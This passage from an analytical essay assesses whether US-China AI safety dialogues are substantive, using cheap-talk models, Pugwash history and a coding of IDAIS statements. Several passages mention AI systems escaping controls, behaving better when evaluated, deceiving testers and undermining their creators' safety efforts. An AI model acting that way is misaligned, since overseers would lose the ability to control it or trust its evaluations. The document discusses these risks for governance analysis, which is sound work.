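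The Americans want their response to match the severity. The engineer wants it to exceed the severity by an amount b, because repairs take time they could spend competing with her company. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wanted. The bigger b is, the more their interests conflict.

The engineer can't credibly report an exact severity. If the Americans believed any number she gave, she would add a little to it, and they know this. She can only communicate rough categories. The largest number of categories that the Americans can distinguish, N, is the largest whole number for which

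2N(N − 1)b < 1

If b is 0.05, three categories give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the limit is three. In the model, "minor" would then cover severities up to about 0.13, "serious" those from there to about 0.47, and "critical" everything higher. Because the engineer is always tempted to exaggerate, her reports of minor flaws are the most precise, and the Americans can trust them most.

If b is 0.25, two categories give exactly 1, but the result must be less than 1. That leaves only one category, so the Americans learn nothing. Even if she were telling the truth about a catastrophic flaw, they would have no reason to believe her.

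N is the maximum number of categories. Lecture slides from Columbia University set out the theorem, which also allows any smaller number, including one. Two delegations with nearly identical interests could still ignore each other simply because each expects the other's words to carry no information.

### Shared accidents and competitive advantage

Under this model, outsiders have reason to treat topics differently. Neither government gains much by misleading the other about how to stop a malfunctioning weapon from starting a war, so b is small and the two sides can tell each other a good deal. But a delegate who describes how far ahead his country's best AI model is, or how many chips his country has, would often like the other side to believe something false. If the two sides' interests conflict enough, his listeners should ignore what he says.

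Kimmel's small survey is consistent with this. The former officials found two topics promising, nuclear risk and security holes in open-source software, and each country suffers if the other handles them badly. But the officials may have had other reasons for their scores.

Many safety topics are also partly about competition. The engineer's warning concerns a real danger, but it also slows down her rival. Outsiders can usually give more weight to an admission than to a warning. If she says her own company's system escaped its controls last month, she embarrasses her employer and gets much less competitive benefit from it. (She might still get some, by frightening the Americans into a pause.)

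A meeting may also achieve more than an exchange of letters. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) extended the Crawford-Sobel model to long conversations in which both sides speak, and found that such conversations can improve the result when b is between 0.125 and about 0.35. That range includes 0.25, where a single message conveys nothing. The model's conversations are idealised and not much like real meetings, so this result only hints that back-and-forth talk helps.

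### What private diplomacy can reveal

Trager argues that cheap talk can convey information even when one state is threatening another. In his main example, from the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality. Germany spent nothing and made no public commitment, so most theories of diplomacy imply that Russia should have learned nothing from the reply. Yet from then on, Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

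Trager's explanation is that Germany took a risk by convincing Russia it was hostile, because a country that thinks another is hostile may find new allies, build up its army or strike first. A German government that cared little about Austria-Hungary would not have wanted to take that risk. An official who privately warns a rival that sabotage of AI data centres could lead to military retaliation takes a similar risk, so the rival has similar grounds for believing him.

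*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, a second paper by Trager (2010), shows that negotiators can gain credibility on one issue by conceding that another matters less. At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that they were not now talking about Laos, to convince him that America would not give way over Berlin. In Trager's worked example, a state is about to make demands on two issues, and its rival initially sees a 60 percent chance that the state would fight over the first. If the state says that only the first issue is worth fighting for, the rival becomes certain that this is true. If the state says that both are, the rival's estimate of the chance that it would fight unless it got its way on both rises only from 36 to 69 percent, because some states that would fight over neither issue say the same thing.

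This suggests that in an AI dialogue, a delegation that calls every agenda item vital reveals less than one that admits some items can wait. The comparison is loose, because Trager models threats of war and, if Yoder is right, reassurance is harder.

Historical evidence suggests that governments take notice of what they are told in private. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager, 2016), a review of the field, reports his finding that about half of the inferences British foreign policy elites recorded between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters, though this doesn't prove that the inferences were correct. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2019) used White House documents from the Berlin Crisis and found that material actions shaped officials' views of the Soviet Union more than any kind of diplomatic message did. But it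 also found that private messages were more precise than public ones, even though going back on a public statement supposedly does a government more harm.

Under Trager's mechanism, private talk is informative only when the temptations to overstate and to understate roughly balance. If a rival is very likely to give in to any demand, everybody has a reason to bluff. If the rival is very likely to refuse and arm itself, an aggressor does better to say nothing until it attacks.

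A remark that convinced the other side in a meeting may reach outsiders as a single line in a readout. Outsiders can still check from the agenda whether the participants spent their time on topics where honest talk was possible.

### Imitation

Once organisers know which signs impress outsiders, they will start to produce them. If a foundation says it will fund only dialogues with a shared technical exercise, applicants will include one.

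In the earlier example, an exercise was strong evidence because only 5 percent of performative dialogues ran one. If that share rises to 30 percent, seeing an exercise raises the outsider's estimate of the chance that the dialogue is substantive from 30 percent to only about 36 percent. Sincere organisers would also respond to the foundation. If 60 percent of substantive dialogues now ran an exercise, the estimate would rise to about 46 percent. The exercise would still be better evidence than a joint statement, but much weaker than before.

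Trager's review draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between signals, which a state can manipulate to give a certain impression, and indices, such as its population or resources, which it can't. Few signs of a good dialogue are as hard to manipulate as a country's population, but some are largely outside the organisers' control. Organisers can write a glowing readout themselves, but they can't easily get an engineer who never attended to adopt the safety test, or a rival delegation to publish the same inconvenient detail in its own account.

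Other signs are hard to fake because faking them means doing the work. If someone answers an unexpected Sunday message within the hour only because a funder might be checking, the contact still works. A laboratory that runs a difficult safety test only for publicity still gets the results. Organisers who want the credit without the effort will look for an easier version, such as a test on a harmless model that everyone knows will pass. Outsiders should ask whether an exercise produced anything surprising or embarrassing. A failed test is more convincing than a set of results with no problems, and so is a case where two laboratories got different results and had to find out why.

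Funders can also wait until after the meeting to choose what to check. If participants promise ten pieces of follow-up work, the funder can pick two at random six months later and examine them closely. Organisers won't know in advance which two will be picked, so they can't safely put all their effort into the ones that look good in publicity.

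## Judging candour: did participants depart from their official lines?

Delegates who only recite their government's policy tell the other side what it could have read on a ministry's website. For a dialogue to correct a false belief or settle a disputed fact, somebody usually has to say something their government's spokesman wouldn't.

Nobody can observe sincerity, so candour has to be defined by acts that a witness could record, and four kinds qualify. Participants might admit a failure or an uncertainty on their own side, as when an engineer says that her company's safety test misses half of the dangerous answers. They might also contradict a compatriot in front of foreign participants, concede a point they had been disputing, or answer a question that their government's position avoids, such as how many false alarms its army would tolerate from an automated warning system.

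Participants show candour when they disclose specific difficulties that only someone who was there could describe, such as "we dropped that test in March because our evaluators kept disagreeing about the results". Vague modesty, such as "we all have much to learn about AI safety", doesn't count because anyone can say it. Rudeness doesn't count either, since a delegate who shouts that American chip controls are a hostile act may only be repeating what his government says, more loudly.

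*More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) reports that most people in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. A retired ambassador can't disclose a failed safety test that nobody told him about. When such a group never mentions technical failures, the choice of participants may explain the silence better than evasiveness does.

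### Comparing a remark with the official line

Before the meeting, an outsider should add each government's position on every agenda item to the baseline, using speeches, regulations and policy papers, and list the questions each government declines to answer. The participants' own earlier statements, which the baseline already records, matter too, because an American professor who has attacked export controls in newspapers for three years shows no new candour by attacking them in Beijing.

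These notes need dates because positions change. If a ministry adopts a policy in June, a delegate who argued for it in July was following the official line, while one who did so in May was either being candid or already knew the change was coming.

Afterwards, the outsider can compare the notes with the readouts, and then with what participants publish or say over the following year. The most useful material is what they say at home in their own language. A conciliatory remark made only in English at a conference in Geneva may have been meant only for foreigners, and may never reach anyone who would object to it. If the speaker repeats it in a Chinese policy journal or in testimony to Congress, the people who could punish them are likely to notice.

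Someone comparing texts from two countries could easily mistake a difference in translated vocabulary for a concession. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the American and Chinese delegations in his dialogue spent some time talking past each other about autonomous weapons. The Americans might say "system" where the Chinese said "platform", and the two sides realised how differently they understood the subject only after they had written down their definitions.

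The last step is to ask who could have punished the speaker, and whether they had any reason to. Hass was candid when he called the 2024 talks "shambolic" on the Brookings podcast, but he risked little because the administration he was criticising had already left office. The same words from a serving official in 2024 would have been much better evidence.

Silence needs the same care, since participants are sometimes being responsible when they withhold information. IAPS worries that participants could leak how capable a country's systems already are, or how to build more dangerous ones. It also lists topics they could discuss with little risk of leaking either, including what developers have learned from trying to assess risks before releasing a model. A delegate who won't describe his country's best military AI may just be obeying the law, but it is more worrying if he can't name one difficulty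 his institution has had with risk assessment.

### How freely Pugwash participants spoke

Historians can apply this test to the Pugwash Conferences better than anyone could at the time, because they have read the instructions that Soviet participants received and the reports those participants wrote afterwards.

The founders of Pugwash claimed scientists shared a common language and could set aside their national allegiances while they talked. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist and its first secretary general, said they came "representing nobody but ourselves". Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, conclude that in practice these allegiances "proved impossible to relinquish". Participants constantly postured along national and bloc lines, especially during crises. Kraft and Sachse think the leaders knew their claim was mostly an unattainable ideal,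 but that it helped attract scientists to the meetings and keep them coming back.

Communist governments chose participants for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020), a study of the Soviet group, describes twelve pages of directives for the 1958 conference at Lac Beauport in Canada. They covered almost every eventuality, down to what the delegates should say about satellites in their opening statement. The delegation's translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, also monitored the early meetings for the KGB.

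The head of the delegation, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, was good at evading questions. In October 1956, while they were planning the first conference, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked him what he thought about the revolution that had begun in Hungary two days earlier. By his own account, Topchiev replied that he couldn't say much because no Soviet newspapers were available and the English ones contradicted each other.

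Western participants had more freedom than Soviet ones, though less than they thought. The American physicist Victor Weisskopf recalled in his memoirs that Soviet delegates always represented their government's position, while Western scientists could express personal views. But in another chapter of the same volume, Sachse shows that the Americans feared that opponents at home would call them communist sympathisers. In 1960 they publicly distanced themselves from Cyrus Eaton, the businessman who had paid for early conferences, because he was too friendly with Moscow. The British Foreign Office at first suspected that the conferences were a communist front. Once it decided the conferences were useful, it tried to influence who attended and what they said.

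Public accounts of the meetings hid most of the conflict. According to the official statement from the 1960 conference in Moscow, the atmosphere was "cordial and constructive". In their internal report, the Soviet delegates complained that the Americans had made accusations from the beginning, and they named the biochemist Paul Doty as a repeat offender. But the delegates may have exaggerated the quarrels, because they had to justify their participation to the Communist Party, which wanted to hear that they had defended its policies against attack.

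Neither document covers participants' informal conversations. The organisers arranged banquets, picnics, beach walks and small private rooms so that participants could talk informally, but Lüscher found little evidence of what they said. Kraft and Sachse add that the leaders preferred to conduct sensitive business in person or by phone and were wary of putting it on paper. So historians know that the formal sessions largely followed bloc lines, but even with access to archives they can't tell how candid participants were in private. Someone working from the readout of a recent AI dialogue has much less evidence than these historians.

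Pugwash's formal sessions would have scored badly on candour, yet scholars have connected Pugwash with the 1963 treaty that limited nuclear testing and with later limits on missile defence. Kraft and Sachse suggest that airing these hostilities may have been the point, because the scientists could only reduce tensions by confronting them. If Pugwash did help bring about those limits, a lack of visible candour is only weak evidence that a dialogue is performative.

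### What participants say about the AI dialogues

DefenseScoop reported that a Chinese speaker at an AI dialogue proposed a 75 percent safety level for military AI. No government seems likely to publicly defend a one in four risk of an accident, so he had probably departed from his official line. But he might have been joking, or testing how the Americans would react.

The only source is one anonymous American, who was paraphrasing from memory. The American also called the speaker an "official", which is odd for a Track II dialogue, so even his role is unclear. It would help to know whether another Chinese participant corrected him, which would itself have been candid, or whether he defended the figure in a later session. Without such details, the remark shows that somebody departed from the official line, but it shouldn't change anyone's view of the dialogue much.

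The same American's account of the accident exercise with the two invented countries is less colourful but more useful. The claim that the Americans won the argument comes from an American, so it needs checking. If the Chinese participants really accepted that general principles weren't enough, they conceded a point, and an outsider can check this by looking at whether they later worked on detailed testing standards.

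On the Brookings podcast, Edelman says Americans have complained for years that technology moves faster than government, but he now hears from Beijing that even the Chinese government can't keep up. He calls this "a really important statement". It would be striking for a Chinese participant to volunteer this, since it concedes a weakness in their own system.

However, Edelman doesn't identify the speaker or say whether the statement was private. If Chinese leaders had already said the same thing in speeches, a participant who repeated it was following the official line. Someone who reads Chinese could check this in an afternoon by searching speeches from before the meeting. The speaker also may not have risked anything, because the statement is very general and doesn't identify a rule that failed or embarrass a particular ministry.

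These accounts all come from Americans, who had little reason to mention their own evasions. Chinese participants might remember asking about American military AI at the same meetings and getting a polite summary of Pentagon policy.

### When the test misleads

A delegate whose frankness seems brave may be following government orders. Beijing might, for instance, tell a delegate to admit that Chinese laboratories have trouble with models that behave better when they are being evaluated, in order to find out whether American laboratories have the same problem. Outsiders should be suspicious if several people from one country make the same admission in nearly the same words, or if an admission comes with an immediate request for the other side to match it.

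An authorised admission can still be valuable. It may be true, and because it comes from the government, it may matter more than one scientist's private doubts. But it is not evidence that the delegate was speaking freely. A dialogue can also remain useful despite a good deal of probing for information. The anonymous American in the DefenseScoop article was sure that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The American considered this acceptable because the US side wanted to convey information, and an intelligence report would get it to Beijing faster.

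The test can also miss a cautious participant who reports accurately at home. In 1959 the physicist Leo Szilard sent the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a paper proposing that the two superpowers keep the peace by threatening each other with nuclear destruction. The proposal contradicted the Soviet policy of complete disarmament. According to Lüscher, Topchiev gave the paper to the Party's Central Committee with a note in which he called part of it a "cynical price list" of cities. He also advised against publishing it in the Soviet press, because the editors would have to attach sharp criticism that might damage relations with Szilard.

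The Soviet leadership received an American's argument in his own words, thanks to the man who had claimed he couldn't comment on Hungary without a newspaper. The paper might never have reached them if Szilard's American colleagues had insisted on dealing only with outspoken Soviet scientists.

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a participant who said very little was listening by reading what their colleagues write later. If a Chinese institute publishes a paper in Chinese after a dialogue explaining why American companies resist outside inspection, and the companies would recognise the explanation as fair, somebody at the dialogue was probably listening.

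The opposite case is a person who speaks freely but has no influence. Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet nuclear physicist and dissident, took great personal risks when he wrote letters to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982 criticising Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of the conferences' East-West dialogue. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that he was increasingly marginalised and persecuted by then, and that the 1982 letter never reached the anniversary meeting in Canada. In 1958, before he became a dissident, an initiative of his had helped bring about a temporary Soviet halt to nuclear tests. Great personal risk is good evidence that a speaker means what they say, but it may also mean that their government has stopped listening. Checking what job the speaker holds a year later can help show whether it has.

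Comparing delegations' candour is particularly misleading because their members aren't equally free to speak. Suppose American academics criticise American AI policy at 80 percent of both substantive and performative dialogues. The likelihood ratio is 1, so their criticism doesn't help distinguish the two. If a researcher from a Chinese state institute admits a specific failure of Chinese regulation at 20 percent of substantive dialogues and 5 percent of performative ones, that admission has a ratio of 4. Its absence has a ratio of about 0.84 (80 percent divided by 95 percent), which hardly changes the odds.

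These numbers are invented, but they show why an outsider shouldn't just count candid remarks. The Americans would have the higher count nearly every time, and a dialogue would look worse for inviting people who have to be careful because their government listens to them. A better method is to compare each participant's remarks with what people in similar jobs in the same country normally say.

Even a candid participant may be unable to get their institution to act. A researcher could honestly support outside testing but work for a company that refuses it. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure that participants understand the limits of each other's influence, so that they don't lose trust when someone's institution later contradicts them.

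### Asking the participants

Interviews could fill in much of what readouts omit, provided that researchers talk to both sides. *Tracking for peace* (de Vries and Maoz, 2013) explored the thoughts, feelings and experiences of participants in Israeli-Palestinian Track II meetings to identify obstacles to the meetings' influence. But it covered only Israeli Jews, and their accounts can't establish whether the Palestinian participants found them as open as they believed themselves to be.

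For an AI dialogue, a researcher could ask each participant separately what they heard that they couldn't have predicted from the other government's public statements. Participants can answer this without admitting that they departed from their own government's line. If five Americans independently describe the same Chinese admission, it probably happened. But if the Chinese participants all remember it as a routine statement of policy, the Americans may not have been familiar with China's public position.

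Even an anonymous survey can identify respondents, because "Chinese, works at a company, specialises in biosecurity" may describe only one person in the room. One solution is to have each participant privately toss a coin before answering the question "Did you say anything that departed from your government's position?" Those who get heads answer yes regardless, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so a yes alone does not show that a participant departed from the official position.

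If 13 of 20 participants answer yes, about 10 of them probably did so because their coin landed heads. The other 3 came from the 10 or so people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 30 percent of the group departed from the official line. With only 20 people, chance could easily shift this estimate by 20 percentage points in either direction. Combining ten similar meetings would reduce that to about 7 points. The method also depends on participants trusting it, and a nervous researcher might reasonably doubt that a security officer would accept the coin flip as an explanation for a yes.

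Organisers often describe talks as "frank" or "candid", but these words don't show that participants departed from their official lines. In diplomatic language, "frank" often means that the two sides disagreed, which they can do without leaving their official positions. After the 1960 Pugwash conference, a smaller group of Soviet and American scientists stayed in Moscow for unofficial talks. Lüscher found that the Soviet scientists described the discussion of relations between the two countries as candid in their report to the authorities, and also assured the Party that they had kept to its line throughout.

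To convince outsiders that a meeting was frank, an organiser could publish one admission that surprised the other side, with the speaker's permission and without their name.

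## Judging a joint statement by its precision and its cost

Organisers publish joint statements more often than embarrassing admissions. The existence of a statement proves little, but its wording can be more informative. A sentence such as "AI developers should take safety seriously" would suit any meeting on the subject. A promise such as "Each laboratory here will send the others its next set of safety test results by 1 March" would be awkward for people who did not intend to keep it.

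### Five questions for each sentence

An outsider can ask of each sentence in a statement who must act, what they must do, by when, how anyone would know whether they had done it, and what the signatories would give up. The outsider can set aside sentences that only describe a danger. The rest are either promises about what the signatories will do or appeals for others to act.

The Oxford statement from IDAIS (2023) calls on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety. It is fairly clear who must act and what they must do, but there is no deadline, and nobody could check the result unless companies published their budgets and agreed on what counts as safety research. A professor gives up almost nothing by signing the statement, while the head of an AI company who meant it would have to move a great deal of money.

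Two people should code the statement separately and then compare their answers. If they can't agree on who must act, the statement probably doesn't make that clear.

In *The Concept of Legalization*, the political scientists Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) use a similar scheme to rate international agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly its rules define what the parties must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority the parties give to a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rules. All three are matters of degree and can vary separately, so a legally binding treaty can still be too vague to check.

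A scientists' statement creates no legal obligations and delegates no authority, although it may ask governments to do both. Readers can easily miss this difference when a statement makes an ambitious proposal for international inspectors.

The question about cost comes from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, in which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states often comply with treaties because they promised only what they would have done anyway. They were responding to some scholars who had concluded, because states comply with most of their treaties, that enforcement matters less than people think. They call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

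Suppose a company already runs safety tests on nine of its ten models. It can keep a promise to test 90 percent of them without changing anything. If it instead promises to test all of its next twenty models and tests nineteen, it breaks the promise but raises its testing rate to 95 percent. So the coder should compare each promise with the baseline before giving credit for keeping it.

Chinese AI companies made a shallow promise of this kind in July 2025, when they updated a set of voluntary safety commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that a new seventh commitment is to take an active part in global dialogues on AI safety. A company could arguably comply by sending someone to an international conference. The sixth commitment now includes preventing risks in "frontier fields", but doesn't define those risks.

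### Coding the IDAIS statements

IDAIS is a good series to code because many of the same people have written statements on similar subjects since 2023. The newest statement comes from the fifth round, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) published the full text in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

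The table counts a sentence as an appeal if it contains "should", "must", "ought to", "recommend", "call on" or "call for". This rule misses appeals worded differently, including some instructions in the London text, but anyone can repeat the count with a search function. An appeal counts as naming who must act if it mentions governments, regulators, developers or another group an outsider could contact. "We", "humanity" and "the international community" don't count. The Shanghai row covers only the three requests in the organisers' summary, from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, so its low numbers aren't evidence that the statement was less precise than the others.

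| Statement | Appeals | Name who must act | Set a deadline | Set a numerical target | Ask for an audit | Promises by signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 (summary only) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| London, April 2026 | 23 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

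A different coder might classify a few of the sentences in the second column of numbers differently, but the zeros are hard to dispute, because none of these appeals has a deadline. The signatories want things done "immediately", "swiftly" or "urgently", which gives outsiders no date after which they could say that someone was late.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing text, contains the only promise, which is that the signatories would build on their list of red lines at future dialogues. In Venice they worked on how to enforce the list, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a post from the research organisation FAR.AI. But neither the Venice nor the London text adds a red line to the original five, so whether the signatories kept their promise depends on whether "build on"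 includes working on enforcement or requires new red lines.

The Beijing text also contains five sentences that resemble promises but only state what "we should" do. One states that "we should immediately implement domestic registration" for AI models above certain thresholds. Computer scientists can't register other people's models, so "we" must mean governments, or perhaps everyone.

### Did precision rise?

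Precision rose in some respects and fell in others. The Oxford statement named who must act in 45 percent of its appeals. That figure fell to 18 percent in Beijing, partly because the red lines are rules for AI systems rather than for people, then rose to 58 percent in Venice and 65 percent in London. The London statement also gives the United States and China in particular a responsibility for coordination, while the Oxford statement refers to "leading AI nations".

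The proposals for institutions became more detailed too. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, proposes an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. Developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that a system is safe, before deploying any model above a certain capability level. The signatories also wanted early-warning thresholds, so that a model would get closer scrutiny before it reached a red line.

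In London the signatories asked governments and developers to agree, in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, this is a request for obligation, but the signatories left the levels for others to decide.

The scientists' funding requests became vaguer over time. In Oxford and Beijing they asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. In Venice they wanted new research funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, and in London they asked for "sustained investment". That last request would be hard for a company to fail, unlike the first. The Venice funds were for independent research, though, so the scientists may have changed their plan rather than become less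 willing to make demanding requests.

The most precise timing in the series is in the London signatories' forecast that non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. The word "certain" gives the signatories some room to dispute a miss, but anyone can check in April 2027 whether the forecast came true. If it plainly didn't, the signatories will look alarmist, so they risk a little more embarrassment with the forecast than with their appeals.

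### Which red lines could anyone test?

In Oxford the scientists recommended "clear red lines" but didn't specify any. In Beijing they specified five, covering self-replication and self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. These are more precise than the Oxford recommendation, but most would be hard to test for.

The first forbids AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Testers could check for copying by putting a model on an isolated computer with its own files and seeing whether it gets a second copy running. Self-improvement is harder to judge. If a model writes most of the code for its successor and engineers approve the changes without reading them, they have given approval, but probably not the kind the scientists intended.

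No system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers can measure the increase by giving volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills and letting half of them use the AI system and the other half only the internet, but they would still need to know how large an increase is substantial. In the London text, the scientists write that controlled studies already show "substantial virology uplift" when people use AI to produce laboratory protocols. Writing a protocol isn't designing a weapon, so the scientists could consistently maintain that no system has crossed the line, and nobody could prove them right or wrong without a threshold.

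The same thing happened with cyberattacks. The Beijing line forbids systems that can autonomously carry out attacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Two years later, the London signatories reported that frontier systems could find and exploit security holes in every major operating system and browser, and that some could carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. They didn't say whether any system had crossed the Beijing line, and the words "red line" don't appear in the London text. If the Beijing statement had set a limit of, say, 10 million dollars of damage on a simulated network, the London signatories would have found it hard to write about cyberattacks without reporting whether any system had crossed it.

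Deception is hard to test for because a system that is very good at it will pass. Researchers can partly address this by training a model to hide a known ability and checking whether other testers find it. The remaining line forbids a system from acting to "unduly increase its power and influence", which nobody can test until someone defines "unduly".

The lines on replication, weapons and cyberattacks are mostly testable once someone supplies thresholds, the line on deception is partly testable, and the line on power seeking isn't testable as written. Such thresholds can be written. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and earlier warning signs for cyber offence, self-replication and strategic deception, among other risks, and a companion report tested 18 large models against them.

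In Shanghai, the IDAIS scientists asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take. Most of the Beijing red lines instead concern what a system is able to do. Developers can test an ability before release, but verifying a ban on an action also requires monitoring the system afterwards. Companies might find that monitoring intrusive, and agreeing to it would be a bigger concession than agreeing to the ban itself.

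### An appeal with a deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025 as the UN General Assembly opened, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), the call's more than 200 signatories included ten Nobel prize winners, former heads of state, and founders and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

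Judged by the five questions, this statement is better than any IDAIS appeal on timing but worse than the Beijing text on what the lines should be, because it mostly leaves that choice to governments. Everyone would know if governments signed a treaty, but the pressure of a deadline could well lead them to produce a vaguer declaration, and it would be harder to tell whether that counted.

By early October 2026, with less than three months left, governments had announced no such agreement, and they look very likely to miss the deadline. The most widely signed text in the meantime was a declaration from a February summit in New Delhi. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed it, including the United States and China, and that it contains no concrete commitments to regulate AI. The idea still has support among people who work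 on AI governance, and The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* puts international red lines first in its list of areas where cooperation is in everyone's interest.

If governments miss the deadline, that won't show that the call's signatories were insincere, because hardly any of them could make a government negotiate. A missed deadline would still be useful because, unlike with the IDAIS appeals, a journalist could ask a foreign ministry on 1 January 2027 why there is no agreement, and the ministry couldn't reply that it is too early to tell.

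### Laying two accounts side by side

When each side publishes its own readout of a meeting, an outsider should get both in the original language and put them in a table. Each topic gets a row, with one column for each side's exact words and a literal translation where necessary. It helps to add rows for agenda items that neither side mentioned. The outsider should then check each side's readouts of earlier meetings, since a phrase that looks like a concession may be one the ministry uses every time.

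Suppose one government announces that "the two sides agreed to report serious AI accidents within 72 hours" and the other announces that "the two sides exchanged views on AI accidents". Readers can safely conclude only that the two governments discussed accidents. The first may be trying to tie the second to a commitment it never made, or the second may be hiding a concession from its critics at home. If the second government says nothing when journalists repeat the 72-hour figure, the first government's claim becomes a little more believable.

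A claim deserves more weight when it appears in the readout of the side it inconveniences. If the government that would have to build the reporting system announces the 72 hours, it gives its own critics something to check. Disputes over names, such as the one over "Super Intelligence" after the September 2026 summit, also deserve a row because each government has to explain the name to its own public.

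How much such differences mean depends on how far two versions differ when everyone wants them to match. The London statement is a good test because Tsinghua AIR printed the English original below what it calls the official Chinese translation.

| English text | Literal sense of the Chinese | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| States should "commit to prevention efforts" | States should commit to working together to prevent these threats | A country could satisfy the English version alone |
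| "Trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives are at stake | Less money and more deaths |
| Non-state actors include "individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities" | Non-state actors are those acting without a government's authorisation | A criminal gang secretly working for a government fits only the English definition |
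| "Some damage is now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid | The Chinese is more pessimistic |

The figures for money and lives are probably a translator's slip, since neither country has an obvious reason to prefer them. The other differences could be accidents too, but the definition of a non-state actor would matter a great deal in a treaty, because the United States and China accuse each other of sponsoring hackers. Someone at Tsinghua also seems to have cared about the word "together". *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an English article from Tsinghua IIIS, the institute Andrew Yao heads, describes "coordinated prevention efforts", which is closer to the Chinese version than the English.

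Scientists who agree with each other can publish a text with this much variation, so a mismatch between two foreign ministries doesn't necessarily mean they disagree.

Accounts can also differ about who agreed. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, reports that "attendees produced a joint statement" at the Oxford round. According to Tsinghua AIR's Chinese account, some of the participants signed it. Both can be true, but only someone who read the Chinese account would know to ask who hadn't signed and why. The reasons may be mundane, since an employer might forbid signing or a civil servant might need permission. In Shanghai, the organisers listed Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent participants. He isn't among the signatories, though two researchers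 from his laboratory are.

Often there is only one account. The IDAIS organisers report that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing red lines. Polite hosts usually express enthusiasm, so an outsider would learn more from a Chinese official account that mentioned the red lines at all. When Geoffrey Hinton met officials in Shanghai in July 2025, the official readouts mentioned safety but didn't specify which dangers they discussed. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised the loss of human control over AI, since he talked about it publicly all week. That is a sensible guess, but it isn't evidence of how the officials replied.

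### When vague wording is worth having

Someone who has negotiated a joint text might object that this method undervalues the hard work of reaching agreement. Eighty-six governments can't agree on a number, and a statement that all of them sign may be worth more than a precise one that six of them sign. The Venice round may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its signatories included an executive from a Singaporean regulator and the chair of a European standards committee. They may have found it harder to endorse a spending target than a professor would. Nobody has published the drafts, so this is a guess.

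But negotiators who accept a vague phrase to get agreement should try to tighten it at the next meeting. The IDAIS scientists tightened their wording on red lines between Oxford and Beijing, and somewhat further in Venice, but they loosened their wording on spending. If the same vague phrase appears in three statements in a row, an outsider can reasonably conclude that nobody is trying to tighten it or that someone is blocking the attempt.

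Vague wording can also hide a disagreement that will matter later. Two delegations might sign a sentence saying that AI should remain "under human control" when one means that a person approves each action and the other means that a person can switch the system off. An engineer reading the sentence wouldn't know which kind of control to build. Organisers can check for such a disagreement by giving both delegations a few concrete cases and asking which ones the sentence forbids.

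The other defence of imprecise statements is that they can create common knowledge that people in both countries are worried. For this purpose, the description of the danger matters more than the list of demands, so the coder should keep the sentences set aside at the start.

The Shanghai statement looks better when judged this way. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed it, found that much of it echoed earlier rounds. But the earlier statements had placed the risks mostly in the future. In Shanghai, the scientists declared that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This claim was new to the series, and having Chinese and Western scientists make it together was probably worth more than another request for safety testing.

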